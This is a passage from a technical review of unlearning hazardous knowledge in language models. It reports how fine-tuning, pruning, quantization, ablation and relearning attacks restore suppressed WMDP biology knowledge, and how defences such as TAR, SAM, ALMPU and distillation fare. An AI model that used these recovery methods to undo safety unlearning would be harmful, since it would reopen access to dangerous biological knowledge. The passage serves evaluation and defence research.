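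On TOFU, SSIUU's advantage held for only one of the two kinds of fine-tuning. After training on a tenth of the forget set, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 31.8% for SSIUU, 45.4% for gradient difference and 88.0% for RMU. After training on Alpaca, all the methods ended between 20% and 27%. None had recovered more than a tenth of the gap to the original 90.4%, so SSIUU had little recovery to prevent. We would expect this weak effect from Yoon and colleagues' explanation, since Alpaca's instructions look nothing like TOFU's questions. Yang and colleagues did not test SSIUU on WMDP.

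If suppression comes from a small adjustment to neurons that also serve other functions, further training could disrupt it without changing the stored facts. That would explain how training on unrelated data could restore the knowledge, but not why training on mathematics should weaken the suppression rather than strengthen it. Yoon and colleagues compared gradients from TOFU. Making the same comparison between mathematics problems and hazardous biology in an RMU model would show whether the two kinds of training change the weights in the same direction.

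### Deleting the responsible weights

Influence scores are estimates, and removing parts of the model is a more direct way to test whether they suppress knowledge. Łucki and colleagues did this with pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero. They scored each weight's importance on the WMDP forget set and on MMLU, then pruned those that mattered only for the hazardous text.

In an ordinary model, deleting these weights should make hazardous knowledge worse. In all three of their protected versions of Zephyr-7B, it made the WMDP biology score better (scores in per cent):

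| Zephyr-7B | Weights deleted | WMDP biology before → after | Gap recovered | MMLU before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.9% | 29.9 → 54.0 | 70% | 57.1 → 56.5 |
| NPO | 2.0% | 29.5 → 40.4 | 31% | 52.1 → 50.0 |
| DPO | 2.4% | 27.9 → 50.4 | 62% | 49.7 → 50.4 |

Setting weights to zero cannot add facts to a model, so the knowledge behind these gains must have been in the remaining weights, and the deleted weights had been suppressing it. RMU needed the smallest deletion, as expected, because it trains only parts of three layers.

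Even 0.9% of Zephyr's weights is more than 60 million, so the change is small only relative to the size of the model. Pruning a weight removes what it did before unlearning as well as the change unlearning made, and some of the deleted weights may have held biological knowledge. The scores are therefore a lower limit on how much knowledge survived unlearning. The model unlearned with NPO recovered the least, as it did under ablation and fine-tuning.

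### Storing the weights at lower precision

Quantization can also undo unlearning, even when nobody intends it to. It stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model fits on cheaper hardware, and people who run open models do it routinely. Quantization involves no training on harmless text, so neither the topic nor the sentence form of such text can explain its effect.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, a different group from the designers of NPO, describe quantization as rounding to a fixed grid. For weights stored with N bits:

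step = largest absolute weight in the group / 2^(N−1)

stored weight = step × round(weight / step)

In their example, the largest weight is 200, so the step is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.56 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 35. With 4 bits, both values round to 25, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 34.4, so the change survives. *QUAIL* (2026), which proposes a method for unlearning that survives quantization, likewise explains that a change smaller than half a step often leaves a weight in the same interval. If most weights round back to their original values, the quantized unlearned model is nearly the same as the quantized original.

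Unlearning methods tend to make small weight changes because their designers want to protect the model's other abilities. These methods use small training steps and add a retain term that keeps the model near its starting point.

Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO, each alone and with two kinds of retain term. One kind rewards correct predictions on the retain set, and the other keeps predictions there close to the original model's. The models had to forget either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. The table shows how closely each model's continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100:

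| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, correct predictions | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, original predictions | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| NPO, correct predictions | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, original predictions | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

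At full precision, models unlearned with a retain term kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and this rose to 83% when their weights were rounded to 4 bits. Rounding hardly changed the retrained model's score, so it doesn't create a memory of the novels. Two 4-bit techniques that adjust the rounding to preserve a model's behaviour on general text gave similar results on the news articles.

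Gradient ascent without a retain term withstood quantization only because it had destroyed the model, which also scored zero on the material it was supposed to keep. NPO without a retain term had also destroyed the model at full precision, but rounding the weights to 4 bits restored some of both the knowledge it was meant to forget and the knowledge it was meant to keep. The methods that best preserve a model are thus the most vulnerable to quantization. All six methods tested belong to the gradient ascent and NPO families, so these results don't carry over to RMU, which trains fewer weights towards a different target.

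To test their explanation, Zhang and colleagues made the weight changes larger. Their method, SURE, takes bigger training steps but updates only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set. For gradient ascent with the original model's predictions as the retain target, the score on the novels after rounding the weights to 4 bits was 16.4 with SURE and 75.6 without it. This supports the view that the original changes were too small to survive rounding. But larger changes can also do more harm. Adding SURE to gradient difference lowered the model's score on a test of truthful answers from 35.1% to 0.2%.

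Newer methods withstand quantization better. The method in *KUDA* (2026) kept its effect on WMDP at both 8 and 4 bits, though the model lost some general ability at 4 bits. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) mostly kept its effect on the Harry Potter novels at 4 bits, but the score for knowledge the model was supposed to forget from the news articles rose by 9.4 points to 28.8. Neither result shows that the knowledge has left the weights. Rounding reverses only weight changes that are small compared with the quantization step, so a method could pass this test by suppressing knowledge with larger changes.

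## Testing whether the knowledge was still in the weights

A higher score after fine-tuning or ablation suggests that the knowledge had stayed in the weights, but fine-tuning might instead have taught the model the answers or made it better at guessing. The model might also have become better at choosing the right letter on multiple-choice questions without being able to write anything useful about the subject.

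### Other reasons for a higher score

Studies of fine-tuning have to assume that the new data does not give away the answers to the test questions, and *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* states this explicitly. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that this assumption can be false. They made 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, ten for each author. The language model Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have learned about these authors in its original training. Fine-tuning it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions still made it significantly better at answering questions it had not been trained on.

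Feng and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations, patterns in the benchmark that help a model answer without knowing the facts. They expected no improvement because the questions concern different people. But with ten questions per author, some held-out questions may have been about the same authors as the training questions. The model may also have learned how to handle the question format. Whatever the cause, a model that had completely forgotten the authors could have improved in the same way, and a researcher could have mistaken this for recovery.

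The objection is strongest when the fine-tuning set is large and resembles the test. It is weaker for RMU models that recovered after training on ten biology texts or on school mathematics, because neither set contains four-option questions from which a model could learn such patterns. Random guessing can't explain those results either, since it would rarely score above about 27% on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions.

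Fine-tuning may also recover little of the knowledge still in the weights simply because its data is in a different format from the data used for unlearning. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned two unlearned models on general biology, once as multiple-choice questions and once as running text. One model had been unlearned with NPO on questions and the other with RMU on running text. Recovery tended to take fewer examples when the fine-tuning format matched the unlearning format.

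### A definition of removal

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) starts with a precise definition of removal. It uses the example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 (the correct answer) or 1949.

Two models trained in versions of history that differ only in this year would have different weights, because their training texts would differ. If unlearning removes the fact from both, nobody can tell from the edited weights which history a model came from. The weights may still differ because training involves chance, but not in any way that depends on the year.

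Let Y be the answer to the question, θ the weights after the original training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has fully removed the information if and only if:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much having the weights reduces uncertainty about Y. If both years are equally likely beforehand, that uncertainty is one bit. If someone could name the right year from the edited weights 90% of the time, the weights would still contain at least 0.53 bits about it. At zero bits, someone with the weights could do no better than guess at random.

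This is much stricter than requiring a low score. A model that always answered 1949 would get the question wrong every time, but anyone who knew about this pattern could infer the right year from it. Gradient ascent and NPO could produce such a pattern, since both specifically lower the probability of the correct answer.

The definition applies only to answers that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, even after unlearning the exact year. Calculating the mutual information for a real model is also impractical, because it would require training many models on both versions of history. Deeb and Roger therefore estimate whether the information is present by trying to extract it.

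### Retraining on some facts and testing others

The test needs a set of independent facts, meaning that someone who knew all but one of them, along with everything else in the training data, could not work out the last. The developer makes the model unlearn the whole set. An attacker then receives a random part of the set, retrains the model on it, and tests the model on the rest.

If the facts are independent, retraining the model on some of them can't teach it the held-out answers. It can only weaken whatever keeps the model from giving such answers, and that effect may extend to the held-out facts because the model unlearned them in the same way.

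Unlike benign fine-tuning, this attack uses data from the forget set, so the attacker must already have hundreds of the hazardous facts. This makes it a better measure of what is in the weights than of how easily an outsider could extract it. Because the facts are independent, researchers can retrain on many more of them without worrying that they are teaching the answers, whereas the earlier runs used only five or ten texts.

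Deeb and Roger published their results in October 2024. They used three sets of facts that models learn in pretraining, the original training on large amounts of text:

- *Years* asks for the dates of major events of the 20th century.
- The MMLU set groups that benchmark's subjects into ten categories with little overlap, and uses five of them for unlearning.
- *WMDP-Deduped* contains 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. Deeb and Roger dropped questions that test a skill rather than a fact, along with any that looked too similar to another question.

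They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions, retrained on four of them (628 questions) and tested on the fifth. They did this twice, with a different test part each time, and averaged the results.

The main model was Llama 3 8B, and the unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference and training on incorrect answers, which uses sentences that state each wrong option as fact. All three methods used plain sentences, while the retraining and the test used four-option questions. Deeb and Roger set the strength of unlearning so that accuracy on the knowledge to be kept fell by no more than 5%.

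RMU and gradient difference clearly lowered accuracy on the unlearned facts, and training on incorrect answers lowered it less. For every method, retraining then restored accuracy on the held-out facts to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy. Retraining also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had released.

Deeb and Roger tested whether the facts survived because unlearning has to protect the model's other abilities. They applied RMU so strongly to the *Years* set that accuracy on the knowledge to be kept dropped to 25%. After retraining, accuracy on the unlearned dates was still high, so more damage to the rest of the model did not remove the dates.

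### Recovery rate and gap recovered

The figure of 88% is what Deeb and Roger call the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

The recovery rate can overstate how much of the lost accuracy retraining restores, because it does not subtract the unlearned model's score before retraining. Suppose the original model scores 60% both before and after retraining, while the unlearned model rises from 25% to 52.8%. The recovery rate is 88% (52.8/60), but retraining closed 79% of the gap between the two models (27.8/35). If the unlearned model had stayed at 25%, its recovery rate would still be 42%, even though it had recovered nothing.

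One advantage of the recovery rate is that it accounts for practice with four-option questions, which could raise any model's score. It divides the retrained model's score by that of an original model retrained in the same way. Most other studies measure the gap recovered by comparing a fine-tuned model with an original that had no such practice.

### Whether the retraining taught the answers

To check that retraining does not itself teach the held-out facts, Deeb and Roger created a fourth dataset, *Random Birthdays*, which pairs invented names with random birth years. They took a model that had never seen these birthdays, retrained it on four parts of the dataset, and tested it on the fifth. The highest accuracy was 31.2%. This is close to guessing, because chance alone can move a score by about five points on a few hundred test questions, and picking the best of several runs raises it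 further.

However, this control covers only the invented birthdays. Deeb and Roger had no Llama 3 that had never been trained on text about 20th-century history or virology, so for the other three sets they relied on their own judgement to choose questions about independent facts. The experiment with Phi-1.5 shows that such a judgement can be wrong.

Leaked patterns still seem unlikely to explain why accuracy returned nearly to its original level on three such different sets. In *Years*, for example, the fact that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980 does not help determine whether Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1971, 1973, 1975 or 1978.

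Deeb and Roger also checked that the test can find hidden knowledge when it is certainly there. They taught a model the invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% of them right. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so the information had to remain in the first half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

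### Facts added by fine-tuning

In an ordinary unlearning run on *Random Birthdays*, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on incorrect answers were below 35%. If the model knew nearly all the birthdays before unlearning, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25%, so these two methods left little for retraining to recover.

RMU's failure here is the paper's most convincing result, because the control shows that the model didn't learn the birthdays from retraining.

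The first version of this dataset gave a different result because a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. With that version, retraining recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and retraining no longer recovered most of the information for two of the three unlearning methods, gradient difference and training on incorrect answers.

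Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which would make them easier to remove. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Among varied answers sampled from unlearned models, the best match to the correct answer often scored above 0.80 out of 1 for facts about real celebrities, but only about 0.60 for TOFU's invented authors.

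The paper's explanation is that unlearning can use the exact texts from which a model learned about the invented authors, while the pretraining texts are unavailable. Deeb and Roger applied RMU and gradient difference to sentences that stated the facts, but the pretrained facts still came back. Having the facts is therefore not enough to remove them from the model, although having the exact training texts might help.

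Both explanations imply that tests on invented facts make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for hazardous biology. This applies to much of the evidence from TOFU.

### What a low score after retraining means

If a model is retrained on some of the facts and then scores high on the held-out ones, the held-out information was still in the weights, provided that the facts are independent. The information may still be there after a low score, because Deeb and Roger would expect retraining on some facts to leave the others hidden if unlearning suppressed each fact in a different part of the network.

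Retraining can also fail to restore knowledge for technical reasons. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) describes retraining unlearned models alongside a reference model that had never seen the forget set. Retraining recovered nothing when the training steps were too small and destroyed the models when they were too large. One training algorithm recovered nothing from any of the models. Unless a researcher has shown that a procedure can restore hidden knowledge, its failure on a new model is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

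A reference model of this kind also shows how much a model learns from the retraining itself. If the hazardous knowledge was acquired in pretraining, making one would require repeating the pretraining without the dangerous texts.

The test is also limited to facts. An ability such as programming does not divide into independent pieces, so there is no obvious way to retrain a model on one half of it and test the other. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety does not strictly require removing knowledge if it can be made hard enough to reach. They prefer to aim for removing it because researchers tend to overestimate how well a model will resist jailbreaks.

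### Later uses of the test

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied the same kind of test to Llama-3.1-8B, retraining on 80% of the unlearned facts and testing on the rest. They used *Years* and a further filtered version of *WMDP-Deduped*. These are their results for RMU (accuracy in per cent):

| Facts | Original | After RMU | After retraining | Gap recovered |
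|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 62% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 90% |
| Years | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 88% |

The lower figure for biology may reflect general damage to the model that retraining didn't fully repair, rather than RMU removing more biology knowledge. Unlearning biology lowered the model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%, the largest drop of the three.

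Xiao and colleagues report the rise in percentage points instead of a ratio. That measure doesn't show a model's final score. Two of their other biology models rose by almost the same amount, 7.3 and 7.6 points, but one ended at 39.5% and the other at 29.7%. In their main comparison, the most resistant biology model, which combines three newer techniques, rose only from 22.8% to 26.4%. This small rise is consistent with either removal of the knowledge or suppression that the retraining failed to undo.

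*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) gives an example of the models' outputs in this test, for a question about the birth year of an invented person. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, gradient difference or training on incorrect answers gave the wrong year before retraining and the right one afterwards. A single question with four options is weak evidence that the information came back. The RMU model produced no readable text before or after retraining, which shows that retraining does not always restore a model's ability to write.

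### Reading the intermediate layers

Reading answers from the activations seems like a more direct way to find hidden knowledge, since it requires no further training. The last step of a language model turns the final residual stream into a score for every possible token. The logit lens applies this step to the residual stream after an earlier layer, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there.

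Łucki and colleagues applied the logit lens to the WMDP biology questions, taking the highest-scoring letter from A to D after each layer as the model's answer. In the original Zephyr-7B, the correct answers were already readable at layer 19 of 32, and accuracy at the best layer was 66.2%. Accuracy at the best layer was only 31.8% for the RMU model, little better than guessing, and 38.6% for the NPO model. For the DPO model, they report 48.2% at the best layer in their table but 56% in their text. Both figures are far above the 27.9% that the model scored in its final output.

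Deleting activation directions and fine-tuning on a few examples both restored more of the biology score in the RMU model than in the other two models, even though RMU appeared to have removed the most knowledge, and DPO the least, by these readings alone.

The logit lens misses this knowledge because it reads activations, which contain only what the network has computed for a particular question. RMU adds its noise at layer 7, before the network has computed the answer. If the noise keeps later layers from retrieving a fact, the fact never appears in the residual stream, even though the weights that store it are unchanged. The noise may also distort what does appear, so that a method designed for normal activations can't read it. Deeb and Roger make the same point about linear probes, which Li and colleagues had used as evidence that RMU does more than mask information.

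Finding correct answers in the intermediate layers is more informative than failing to find them. The DPO result shows that the model still computes many of the right answers there and suppresses them in later layers, as expected after refusal training.

### Multiple-choice scores and written answers

Even if the information was in the weights all along, a restored WMDP score may overstate what the model can do with it. Besides the usual scoring by letter, Feng and colleagues tried a method that leaves out the letters and the list of options. It scores each possible answer a by how probable the model finds its text after the question q, averaged over the answer's length |a|:

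score of a = (1 / |a|) × log P(a given q)

Fine-tuning unlearned Zephyr models returned accuracy on WMDP biology to about the original level when scoring used the answer letters. Accuracy recovered less when scoring used the answer texts, particularly for NPO. An attack through the prompt showed the same dependence on format, reaching 53.9% by letter but only 26.3% in written answers.

The low text scores for NPO are ambiguous because NPO training directly lowers the probability of the correct answers. A model could assign those answers a low probability and still have the information needed to recognise them. The text score may therefore overstate how much knowledge the unlearning removed, although the letter score may overstate how much the attack recovered.

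Reading what a model writes gives a better idea of how useful it would be to an attacker. The researcher who tested six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in August 2026 had the RMU and ILU-RMU models write out their answers after ablation. The researcher then compared questions that the models newly got right with questions they had answered correctly throughout (per cent of answers):

| Model and questions | Reasoning supports the answer | Right letter without support | Contradictory or incoherent |
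|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly correct | 40 | 23 | 37 |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63 | 0 | 37 |
| ILU-RMU, newly correct | 47 | 10 | 43 |
| ILU-RMU, correct throughout | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Even among the answers that were correct throughout, and so did not need to be restored by ablation, 37% to 40% lacked sound reasoning. Much of the problem must therefore come from lasting damage to the models.

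The samples were small. All the percentages are consistent with groups of 30 answers, in which case the difference between newly correct and always correct answers is seven answers for RMU and four for ILU-RMU. Differences of that size could be due to chance, so it is uncertain whether recovered knowledge is less usable than knowledge the model never lost.

Łucki and colleagues used ablation to fully restore the RMU model's biology score, showing that the model could again recognise as many right answers as before unlearning. This is evidence that unlearning had not removed the knowledge, but it does not establish that the model could explain those answers or write them without seeing the options. To show full recovery of those abilities, a study would have to ask the restored and original models the same open questions and have experts check the facts in both sets of answers.

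## Whether any method withstands the same interventions

The losses behind RMU, NPO and gradient difference don't measure how a model would behave after someone modified it. Easy recovery might therefore be a flaw of these methods rather than of unlearning in general. Researchers have since tried to train unlearned models to resist such modifications. Others have copied the unlearned behaviour into a fresh network, or kept hazardous text out of the original training data.

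Shankar and colleagues surveyed research up to mid-2026 and concluded that none of the families of methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting, which they define as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. They consider anything less inadequate for hazardous knowledge. Still, a method that misses that standard could make recovery much slower or more expensive.

If fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't restore the hazardous knowledge, and the model still works, that is some evidence that the knowledge was removed. Fine-tuning on hazardous data can teach the knowledge again to any model that can still learn, so it is more useful to compare the unlearned model with one that never had the knowledge. If the knowledge was removed, both should need the same amount of training to learn it.

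### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which includes fine-tuning attacks in training. TAR first unlearns with Random Mapping, which pushes the hazardous activations of each token towards a different random vector, rather than all towards one vector as RMU does. This should make directional ablation harder because the tokens no longer share one direction, but Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR only against fine-tuning.

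TAR then repeats three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the attack is working at several points along the way.
3. Return to the weights from before the attack and adjust them so that the same attack would work less well.

With θ for the weights before the attack, the loss is:

TAR loss = λ × average over simulated attacks of tamper loss(θ after the attack) + retain loss

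The factor λ sets how much resistance counts relative to the model's other abilities. TAR treats the changes made by the attack as fixed, so it doesn't have to trace how each weight in θ affects all 64 steps, as an exact calculation would.

The choice of tamper loss turned out to be important. One option was to raise the attacker's prediction loss as far as possible. The model then learned to make this loss shoot up in the first few steps, but it soon came down again. TAR instead rewards high entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability p over all possible next tokens:

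entropy = −sum over all tokens of p × log p

Entropy is highest when the model gives every token the same probability, which makes its predictions uninformative. With this tamper loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the result in 26 ways, each time with 500 steps of fine-tuning. They also tested the two parts of TAR separately (scores in per cent):

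| Llama-3-8B | MMLU, unrelated subjects | WMDP biology before attacks | Average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.3 | 70.5 | – |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Random Mapping alone | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Simulated attacks alone | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

On average, the attacks recovered 86% of the gap with RMU but only 17% with TAR. However, TAR lowered the score in unrelated subjects by 12.6 points, compared with 1.5 for RMU.

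The attack data was mostly related to the hazardous knowledge but not openly hazardous. Of the 26 attacks, 20 used texts on cell biology, only two used the hazardous papers in the WMDP forget set, and four used other biology-related text, alone or combined with the cell biology texts. An average over all 26 also understates the risk, since an attacker can try several attacks and keep the best result. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance varied against LoRA fine-tuning and against some step sizes that the simulated attacks had not covered.

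### Resistance without removal

A low score after an attack on TAR doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. The model trained with simulated attacks alone scored 47.3% before the real attacks, so it clearly still contained a good deal of hazardous biology knowledge. Fine-tuning on biology then lowered its score to 35.5% because TAR had made fine-tuning destructive.

Two other observations fit this explanation. When TAR kept the WMDP score low, the attacked model also did badly in other subjects. In one attack that Tamirisa and colleagues followed closely, the model's predictions stayed almost evenly spread over its whole vocabulary for about 200 steps. An attacker gets little use from such a model, so TAR may still be a worthwhile defence. However, a gentler or less familiar intervention might still recover the knowledge.

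An earlier version of TAR had such a weakness. Attacks that trained on retain-set and forget-set text in sequence raised its biology score to 58.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of this attack to the simulations, which lowered the score after the full attacks to 29.7%. The average over all 26 attacks also fell, from 44.9% to 35.2%. Designers can evidently repair a weakness like this if they find it before attackers do.

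In the more relevant test for removal, the TAR model was fine-tuned on harmless economics texts and still worked afterward. Its score on MMLU's economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But this fine-tuning changed the weights in much smaller steps than most of the attacks did, so it might not have restored the knowledge in any unlearned model. There is no matching result for RMU to compare.

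Qi and other researchers later found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order in which the attacker presented the training texts. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced their earlier, more favourable results to a software fault that had limited their tests to orders that had already occurred during training. After they corrected the fault, the protection was consistent for 500 steps but not for 1,000.

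*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites the tests by Qi's group and by Che and colleagues as evidence that TAR struggles to resist fine-tuning and damages the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison of defences because they considered it resource-intensive and delicate. Researchers are still finding weaknesses in defences of this general kind, as the title of *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) indicates.

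### Flattening the loss around the unlearned weights

Simulating dozens of training steps for every adjustment of the weights takes a lot of compute. Considering only the worst small change an attacker could make to the weights takes less. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) adapts sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which other researchers had developed to help models generalise.

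After Zephyr-7B was trained with NPO to unlearn WMDP biology, fine-tuning it for a single pass through 20, 40 or 60 texts from the forget set was enough to make it give harmful answers again.

SAM replaces the forget loss at the current weights θ with the highest forget loss anywhere within a small distance ρ of them:

SAM forget loss = max of forget loss(θ + δ), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

Let g be the gradient of the forget loss. A small change δ raises the loss by approximately g·δ. For a change of length ρ, this is largest when δ points in the same direction as g, which gives:

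SAM forget loss ≈ forget loss + ρ‖g‖

Training therefore has to make the forget loss low and its slope small. If the forget loss is 2, the gradient has length 30 and ρ is 0.01, the slope adds 0.3. An attacker who tries to reverse the unlearning follows the same slope uphill, so each step achieves less when the slope is small.

Fan and colleagues report that SAM consistently improved resistance to relearning from forget-set text on WMDP. Other ways of smoothing the loss, such as averaging weights from several points in training, also helped. But a flat region protects a model only while its weights stay inside it, and fine-tuning can move them well beyond the radius ρ. The knowledge may still be in the weights and become accessible just outside the region.

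Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested SAM against longer attacks in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They made small models unlearn either Korean or multiplication and division, then attacked them by training on the same subject. Models unlearned with SAM recovered substantially more of what they had lost when the attack lasted 500 steps, as did models unlearned with RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material. On WMDP, RepNoise was also much more vulnerable when the attacker slightly shrank all the weights before fine-tuning.

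### Invariance training

Invariant LLM unlearning (ILU) aims to keep hazardous knowledge suppressed whichever harmless task someone later fine-tunes the model on. It borrows from invariant risk minimization, a technique for finding one solution that works across several datasets.

In the August 2026 test of six unlearned Llama models, ILU reduced the recovery of hazardous knowledge after fine-tuning on school mathematics but was far from preventing it.

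Even this partial resistance does not necessarily mean the knowledge was removed. Ablating an unlearning direction recovered about as much knowledge from RMU with ILU as from plain RMU. So ILU made the knowledge harder to recover by changing the weights but not by changing the activations. A defence tested only against fine-tuning could have the same weakness.

### Perturbing selected attention heads

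*A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (Tian and Zhou, AAAI 2026) simulates the attack inside the activations. Its method, ALMPU, builds on RMU and first looks for the attention heads most involved in hazardous knowledge. (Each layer's attention mechanism consists of several heads, which read from earlier tokens independently.) ALMPU freezes the model's weights, multiplies each head's output by adjustable factors, and trains these factors to predict hazardous text. The heads whose factors change most become the targets.

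Unlearning then alternates between two steps. One updates the weights with the usual RMU losses. The other holds the weights fixed and trains a vector, added to the output of each selected head, to bring the model's predictions on hazardous text back toward the original model's. These vectors simulate an attacker's attempt to restore the knowledge.

Tian and Zhou say this forces the model to find a form of unlearning that survives such perturbations. However, they also say that the weights are updated without the perturbations. If so, it is unclear how training could make the model withstand the simulated attack.

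They tested ALMPU on Zephyr-7B by fine-tuning it on text from the WMDP biology forget set. The original model answered 64.6% of the biology questions correctly. These are the scores after fine-tuning, in per cent:

| Zephyr-7B | Before | 5 texts | 10 texts | 20 texts | 50 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.1 | 40.8 | 48.4 | 61.8 | 63.9 |
| NPO | 30.0 | 47.5 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 64.0 |
| ALMPU | 29.9 | 29.1 | 33.3 | 45.4 | 57.8 |

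Fine-tuning on ten texts closed 54% of the gap left by RMU but only 10% of the gap left by ALMPU. With 50 texts, the figure for ALMPU rose to 80%. ALMPU increased the number of texts an attacker needs, but 50 is still a small number. Most of the knowledge had probably stayed in the weights, because 50 texts are too few to teach the model that much.

After fine-tuning on 500 harmless passages from Wikipedia, ALMPU scored 31.9% and plain RMU scored 31.5%, so ALMPU offered no advantage over RMU. NPO rose to 60.2%. RMU's low score does not establish that it removed the knowledge, because in other experiments ten general biology texts restored almost all of the score in the same base model, and school mathematics did so in Llama.

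Tian and Zhou think their RMU model held up better than the one Łucki and colleagues tested because Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. That can't be the whole explanation, since Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned their RMU model on running text. Differences in the Wikipedia material or the training settings may also have contributed. Researchers should therefore test a defence by fine-tuning on several kinds of harmless data, under settings known to restore hazardous knowledge in an unprotected model.

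ALMPU's effect on general capability is also unknown, because Tian and Zhou report no MMLU scores. They find that reading answers from the intermediate layers gives accuracy close to chance, but the same is true of models treated with RMU, and their knowledge returned under other interventions.

### Whether the original weights are the problem

All these defences edit a network that has already learned the hazardous material. Lee and colleagues tested whether this is the underlying problem, using a target that real unlearning methods can only approximate.

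They trained a language model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model, the oracle, on the English text alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions for both languages almost exactly matched the oracle's. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean nearly perfectly.

For comparison, they trained a network with random starting weights to match the same oracle. Matching one model's predictions to another's is known as distillation, and the model that supplies the predictions is the teacher. If p is the probability that the teacher gives to a possible next token and q is the probability that the student gives to it, the loss is:

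distillation loss = average over the text of [sum over possible next tokens of p × log(p / q)]

The loss is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It came close to zero for both students.

All three models then trained on Korean for up to 500 steps. The student that started from the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the oracle, while the one that started from random weights took about as long as the oracle. The same happened when the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

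The two students had learned from the same teacher and behaved almost identically, but they had started from different weights, so the faster recovery must come from something left over in the original weights. This suggests that the weakness isn't specific to RMU or NPO. Fine-tuning an existing model's outputs can leave the unwanted ability easy to recover, even when the target is ideal.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network

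Real developers don't have an oracle, but they can use an unlearned model as the teacher. Lee and colleagues trained models to unlearn Korean or arithmetic with gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly on the forget set. They then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized network.

The distillation data still included Korean text, but the student learned to imitate the teacher's predictions instead of the text itself. Those predictions reflected what the teacher knew on English text but contained almost no useful information on Korean text. The student also didn't inherit any old weights in which knowledge of Korean could remain hidden.

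Distillation made every unlearning method more resistant to relearning, in some cases nearly as resistant as a model trained only on filtered data. The amount of protection depended on which unlearned model was distilled. In arithmetic, the MaxEnt model scored 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. The RMU model scored 62% and 6.8%, and distilling it gave less protection.

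These tests retrained the models on the forgotten subject itself, which is a harder standard than fine-tuning on harmless data. Lee and colleagues did not try directional ablation, but it should recover little, because the student never had an intact ability that was then suppressed. However, English and Korean are much easier to separate than virology and ordinary biology, and Korean made up half of the training text. If an unlearned teacher's predictions still contain some hazardous facts, the student can learn them.

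### Damaging the network before distillation

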